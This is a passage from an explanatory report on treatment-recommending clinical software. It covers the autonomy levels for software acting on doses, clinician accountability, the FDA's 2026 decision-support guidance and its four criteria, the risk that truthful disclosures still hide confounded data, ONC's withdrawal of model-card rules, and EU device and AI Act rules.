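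Someone has to review the cases where doctors override the system's advice. If doctors keep rejecting thiazides and writing "frail" as the reason, the developers have found a missing confounder and can start recording it. But doctors won't override bad advice that matches their own habits, so the same person should also check a sample of the advice they accepted against trial results, where those exist. A hospital can measure how well its doctors catch errors by planting some in simulated cases, as Festor and colleagues did. It should include errors that resemble common practice, not just extreme doses.

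These requirements also matter for regulation because the FDA's criteria for some clinical software include whether clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much a review can achieve also depends on what the software does before and after it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) proposes five levels. The table applies them to insulin, with invented examples.

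| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| A0: informational support | The software shows recent blood sugar readings |
| A1: advisory decision support | It recommends a higher dose, and the doctor writes the order |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, which takes effect only if the doctor approves it |
| A3: bounded delegated action | It changes the dose within set limits, without approval each time |
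| A4: adaptive autonomous management | It manages the treatment over time and adapts its plan to the patient's response |

The level is assigned to a particular action in a particular workflow, so one product can be at A1 for choosing a drug and A3 for adjusting its dose. Liu and Liu emphasise the boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the software starts to prepare actions that it can carry out, and a person must give explicit and informed approval for each case. At A3, it starts to act without that approval.

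According to Gupta, the FDA cleared UpDoc in 2025, which gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes within targets and limits that clinicians set. This sounds like A3, so some software may already have crossed the second boundary.

The experiments on clinicians mostly tested A1, because participants entered their own prescriptions. Their results may be too optimistic for A2, where a prepared order makes agreement the easiest option. At A3, nobody reviews each dose, so safety depends on the software's limits, monitoring and evidence gathered beforehand. Liu and Liu propose that hospitals write down what the software may do and under which conditions, and link this authority to local evidence in a safety case. They regard more autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

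The scheme is a proposal, and its worked examples don't establish that any system is safe. Its levels describe who authorises an action, not how good the advice is. A chart of how similar patients fared would probably count as A0, but if the chart is confounded, it can lead a doctor to the wrong drug as surely as a direct recommendation can.

### Who answers for the decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue in a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that treatment decisions should stay with clinicians however accurate AI becomes. According to *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they think choosing a treatment is different, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should take,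 and often there is no single correct answer. Many patients differ from those in trials or want something other than what the trial measured. For these patients, departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

Parsons and Rodman see accountability as the clinician's lasting role. They argue that a doctor who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. They add that this accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision instead of merely approving what the software proposes.

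This is a strong argument for involving a person who knows what the patient wants, but a weaker one for relying on that person to catch confounded advice. Accountability gives a doctor a reason to be careful, but she can be careful and still not know that an estimate is biased. Accountability may also push her towards common practice, since a bad result is easier to defend if most colleagues would have done the same. And if the software's developers don't disclose how they compared the treatments, she will have to answer for a judgement she couldn't check.

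## The FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support

American doctors can use some treatment recommenders that no regulator has reviewed, because the law does not count them as medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and developers need its clearance or approval to sell many of them. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes clinical decision support from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria.

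The FDA has published guidance on how it interprets the criteria. It released a final version in September 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026. It issued the current text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January, with only a minor correction to the 6 January version. The guidance is not binding, so developers can meet the criteria in other ways, but the criteria are law and the FDA cannot change them.

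### The four criteria

Software has to meet all four criteria to escape device regulation. The examples in the table come from the guidance.

| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | It reads a potassium result in the health record | It reads a continuous glucose monitor |
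| 2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, test results, guidelines and published studies | It uses a radiologist's written report | It uses a file of the patient's genetic variants |
| 3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision | It ranks treatments for an irregular heartbeat | It calculates insulin doses for a patient to take |
| 4. The professional can independently review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on it | It matches a patient with kidney failure to a named guideline | It predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours |

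The first two criteria depend partly on how often somebody measures the patient. A single blood sugar result is medical information, but repeated readings from a monitor form a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. In its examples, software can use a hospital patient's daily blood results without being a device, but software that analyses repeated tests for heart damage taken over 24 hours is a device.

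### Lists, single recommendations and urgent advice

A doctor choosing a follow-on treatment usually has several options, and software that lists or ranks them meets the third criterion. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a prioritised set of treatments based on the progression of a patient's cancer and the treatments so far. Another is software that recommends several options for intravenous fluids based on daily blood results. Neither is a device, provided the doctor can review the basis for the advice.

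Software that recommends only one treatment fails the third criterion, because the FDA regards it as directing the doctor. Under the 2026 guidance, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, it is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The FDA has not examined or approved the software, and it could change the policy without a new law.

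The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate" or explain who decides which options qualify. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors can often treat the same infection with any of several antibiotics, so it is not obvious why only one would be appropriate.

At a March 2026 town hall about the policy, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that software with a single risk score would qualify "where providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate" (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). This test is looser, because it might be appropriate to show a doctor one score, or one drug, even when several drugs would be reasonable.

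Urgent advice fails the fourth criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review it, and the FDA expects automation bias to increase under time pressure. Enforcement discretion does not cover such software, since it applies only to software that fails the third criterion alone. Deoras added that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails. The result depends on how soon the doctor has to act, and the guidance sets no limit in minutes or hours.

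### What developers should tell clinicians

The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. They should list the inputs and explain how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data need to be. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the general method (such as pooled trials, an expert panel or machine learning), the data and the results of validation studies.

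With each recommendation, the software should show what is known and unknown about the patient, including any missing or corrupted inputs. It should put the most useful information first to avoid overwhelming the doctor. Developers may need to test whether doctors can use this information, but Deoras said the FDA had no specific recommendations for such tests.

Two of the FDA's examples show how disclosure affects whether a program counts as a device. One program ranks drugs for cancer and the other ranks drugs for depression, both using the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The cancer program is not a device. It gives doctors the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings on each drug's label.

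The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full reports, identify the closest studies or show the warnings. The FDA does not suggest that its ranking is less accurate. The developer could apparently avoid device regulation by supplying the missing information.

None of the guidance's 32 examples of device software is a model that uses earlier patients' records to predict how a patient will respond to a treatment. The closest are the depression program and a few tools for urgent situations, such as one that recommends an antidote for poisoning with the heart drug digoxin. One example on the list of non-device software does predict a response. It identifies which class of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to work best for a patient, and the FDA does not specify what evidence the prediction should rest on.

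Under the guidance, software remains a device if it generates a specific diagnosis from information that nobody can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". Accepted sources generally include peer-reviewed papers, clinical guidelines and textbooks.

### Applying the criteria to four kinds of tool

The guidance does not classify any of the systems described in earlier sections. The table shows how its criteria would probably apply to them.

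| Tool | Inputs (criterion 1) | Form of the advice (criterion 3) | Chance to review it (criterion 4) | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order recommender | Pass: diagnoses, orders and single test results | Pass: ranked list | Pass if the decision is not urgent | Not a device for routine care; a device in emergencies |
| Similar-patients display | Pass: readings from clinic visits | Pass: several treatments side by side | Pass if the developer explains the comparison | Probably not a device |
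| Sepsis dosing policy | Fail: repeated readings from monitors | Fail: one dose of each drug | Fail: urgent | Device |
| Second-drug chooser | Pass, unless it reads a glucose monitor or genetic sequence | Pass for a list; usually fail for a single drug | Pass if the developer explains the ranking | Probably not a device if it shows a list |

The second criterion is the hardest to apply to the three tools that are probably not devices. A patient's diagnosis and test results are clearly medical information, but these tools also depend on the records of thousands of earlier patients, and it is unclear whether those count. The FDA's examples of other medical information are guidelines, published studies and anything "similarly independently verified and validated". A company's database of patient records may not meet that standard.

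Another FDA example, however, describes software trained on 100,000 cases that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. The software is a device only because the developer discloses too little about the inputs, the data and the main reasons for each recommendation. The FDA tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it is not said to fail, so training on patient records alone does not seem to make software a device.

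The rankings from OrderRex, the Stanford order recommender, would be easy to explain because the software only counts how often doctors placed each order. But its lists reflect common practice, whereas the order sets in the FDA's examples are based on evidence or guidelines. All five cases in OrderRex's trial were emergencies, and a version intended for such patients would probably be a device, even if the same software for stable patients would not.

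One of the FDA's examples resembles a similar-patients display. The software compares how far a patient with chronic lung disease walks each day with figures for similar people in a database, and it doesn't count as a device if the developer explains it properly. Epic's Best Care Choices instead compares the results of different drugs, which is much harder to get right.

The AI Clinician is the clearest case because it would fail every criterion. It would fail the second because the FDA does not treat patterns from monitors as medical information. Offering several doses instead of one would not be enough to meet the criteria.

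Whether the second-drug chooser is regulated as a device may depend on how many options it shows. Suppose it ranks an SGLT2 inhibitor first, a DPP-4 inhibitor second and a sulfonylurea third for a patient whose metformin no longer works. It meets the third criterion if it shows all three, but not if it shows only the first. The exception should not apply in that case, because the other two drugs are also reasonable. A developer could therefore avoid device regulation by displaying the whole list, even though the ranking and any confounding in it would be the same.

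It is unclear which software for drafting clinical notes must meet the four criteria. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the American law firm Covington, points out that the FDA has previously treated some help with documentation as administrative support, which does not have to meet them. But a program that drafts the treatment plan in a doctor's note could influence the treatment as much as a recommender does.

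### A test with confounded data

For software outside device regulation, the FDA asks developers to give a basis for the recommendation that the doctor can review. The guidance does not mention confounding, and the FDA does not ask these developers to show that a recommended treatment leads to better outcomes than the alternatives.

The disclosures the FDA recommends give little protection against a wrong recommendation. In the 1,000-patient example, an outcome predictor trained without severity data ranked drug A first, although drug B was better for everyone. Its developer could make every recommended disclosure, and the predictor would still rank A first.

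| Recommended disclosure | What the developer could truthfully write |
|---|---|
| Purpose | For doctors choosing between drugs A and B after a first drug has failed |
| Inputs | Diagnosis and earlier drugs, from the health record |
| Method | Machine learning, trained to predict bad outcomes on each drug |
| Data | 1,000 patients, of whom 600 took A and 400 took B |
| Validation | Among new patients, 15.3% had a bad outcome on A and 33% on B, as predicted |
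| Missing inputs | None for this patient |

Following the ranking would lead to more bad outcomes than if doctors chose unaided, even though a doctor who read all this would have good reason to trust it. The last row is true because the software received every input it expected. A warning about missing inputs reveals a missing test result, but not a variable that the record never contained.

Parts of the guidance could support a stricter reading. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", and severity is surely material here. In the cancer example, the developer's summary of each study includes whether it was randomised. A careful developer might conclude that it should disclose that severity was missing and how doctors chose the treatments. But the guidance gives no test for what is material, and a developer may not know which of the doctors'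 reasons are missing.

The FDA could not have added a fifth criterion about treatment effects, because Congress set the existing four in law. As a safeguard, the law lets the US health secretary return software to device regulation after a comment period, by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But someone would first have to notice the danger, which is hard when a system has learned from confounded data.

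Device regulation would not guarantee good evidence of treatment effects either. Developers can bring many moderate-risk devices to market, often without a randomised trial, by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. But the FDA could at least ask how the developer had compared the treatments.

### The argument over lighter rules

Companies objected strongly to the 2022 guidance. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, calls its record for pushback dismal. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* describes two of the problems. Software had to offer more than one possible diagnosis, even if the patient's history made one unmistakable. Developers also had to describe the algorithm's logic in detail, which is hard for machine learning. The new guidance lets them summarise their general approach instead.

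According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA wanted to "adapt to the times". There is a good case for some of the changes. Adding an implausible diagnosis to satisfy a rule helps no one, and delay leaves patients without useful advice. If doctors are overlooking SGLT2 inhibitors for patients with heart failure, a program that reminds them of the guideline could do a lot of good, and a long device review would add little to the evidence from the trials behind the guideline.

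The argument against the exemption is that clinicians may not catch bad advice when they review it. The law exempts software because a professional can check the basis for its advice, but in the antidepressant experiment, explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' choices. Excluding software for urgent decisions from the exemption addresses haste, but even a doctor with plenty of time may miss a confounded recommendation.

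Both arguments are stronger for some software than for others. When a program applies a guideline or a drug label, other people have already examined the evidence, and a doctor can check whether the program applied the guideline or label correctly. When a program derives a new comparison of two drugs from patient records, there may be no earlier review to rely on. The guidance partly separates these cases by calling for accepted sources, but it is unclear how that applies to software trained on records.

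### The American certification rules

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another part of the US health department, briefly required more disclosure. Its certification of EHR software is voluntary, but 99% of hospitals had a certified system in 2024, and many need one to avoid Medicare payment cuts.

ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, covered "predictive decision support interventions". DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) explains that the term included any model that learned relationships from training data and produced a prediction or recommendation, whatever its risk or intended use. The rule therefore covered systems that recommended orders or chose a second drug, even if they were not medical devices. Developers had to comply by the end of 2024, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1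 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2023).

Under HTI-1, developers had to supply what became known as a model card. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) lists the card's contents, which included the tool's intended use, intended patients, known risks, training data and external validation. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, the duty also covered other companies' tools if the EHR developer supplied them as part of its certified product. It did not cover every tool that a hospital bought separately.

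ONC has now withdrawn these requirements. Under its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, developers no longer have to provide model cards or manage the risks of predictive tools as a condition of certification from 28 December, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* page presents the rule as a way to cut developers' costs and support innovation. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that, when ONC proposed the change, it also argued that model cards had shown no clinical usefulness.

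The American Hospital Association, whose members buy the software, asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. A hospital committee deciding whether to buy a tool could use a model card, even if ONC is right that few doctors read one during a visit. But a model card, like the FDA's recommended disclosures, could be accurate and still not reveal confounding.

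Once HTI-5 takes effect, the FDA's fourth criterion will be one of the main federal incentives for developers to disclose how a recommender works. Oddly, it rewards disclosure by removing the software from FDA oversight. Developers usually judge for themselves whether their software qualifies, though they can ask the FDA for a ruling.

### The rules in the European Union

European law has no comparable exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device. It is class IIb if a decision based on that information could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess devices in all three classes.

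A similar-patients display or second-drug chooser would probably be in class IIa or higher, and a sepsis dosing policy in class III. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended, which is a stronger requirement than giving doctors a basis to review. This evidence doesn't always have to come from a randomised trial, so a confounded comparison could still be accepted if the notified body didn't question it.

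The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases and gaps, and to state their assumptions about what the data measure. To do this thoroughly, a developer would have to consider why doctors chose each treatment. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the risk of automation bias.

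These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation is the main check on treatment recommenders in Europe.

### Who answers for an unreviewed tool

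An American doctor who follows bad advice from software that no regulator has reviewed is still responsible for the prescription. In malpractice cases, courts generally ask whether the care met the professional standard, and a software recommendation is not a defence in itself. The hospital may be responsible for how it chose, installed and monitored the tool. Patients may also be able to sue the developer, but the law on harm from software advice is unsettled and varies between states. In December 2025, the US health department asked for public comment on liability for clinical AI, among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark A Strategic Pivot In Federal Health IT Policy*.

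Other duties remain after the changes in certification. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check their obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) notes that one federal civil-rights rule specifically covers discrimination in the use of decision support tools for patient care. That rule offers little protection against confounding, because a recommender can treat every group of patients equally and still recommend the worse drug to all of them.

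Hospitals therefore have to do much of the checking. Legal 500 expects that many features certification used to guarantee will now depend on contracts, and it advises hospitals to review theirs. A large hospital group could refuse to buy a recommender unless the developer explained how it had compared the treatments and which reasons for prescribing were missing from the data. A small clinic is unlikely to have the statisticians to ask those questions or the bargaining power to insist on answers.
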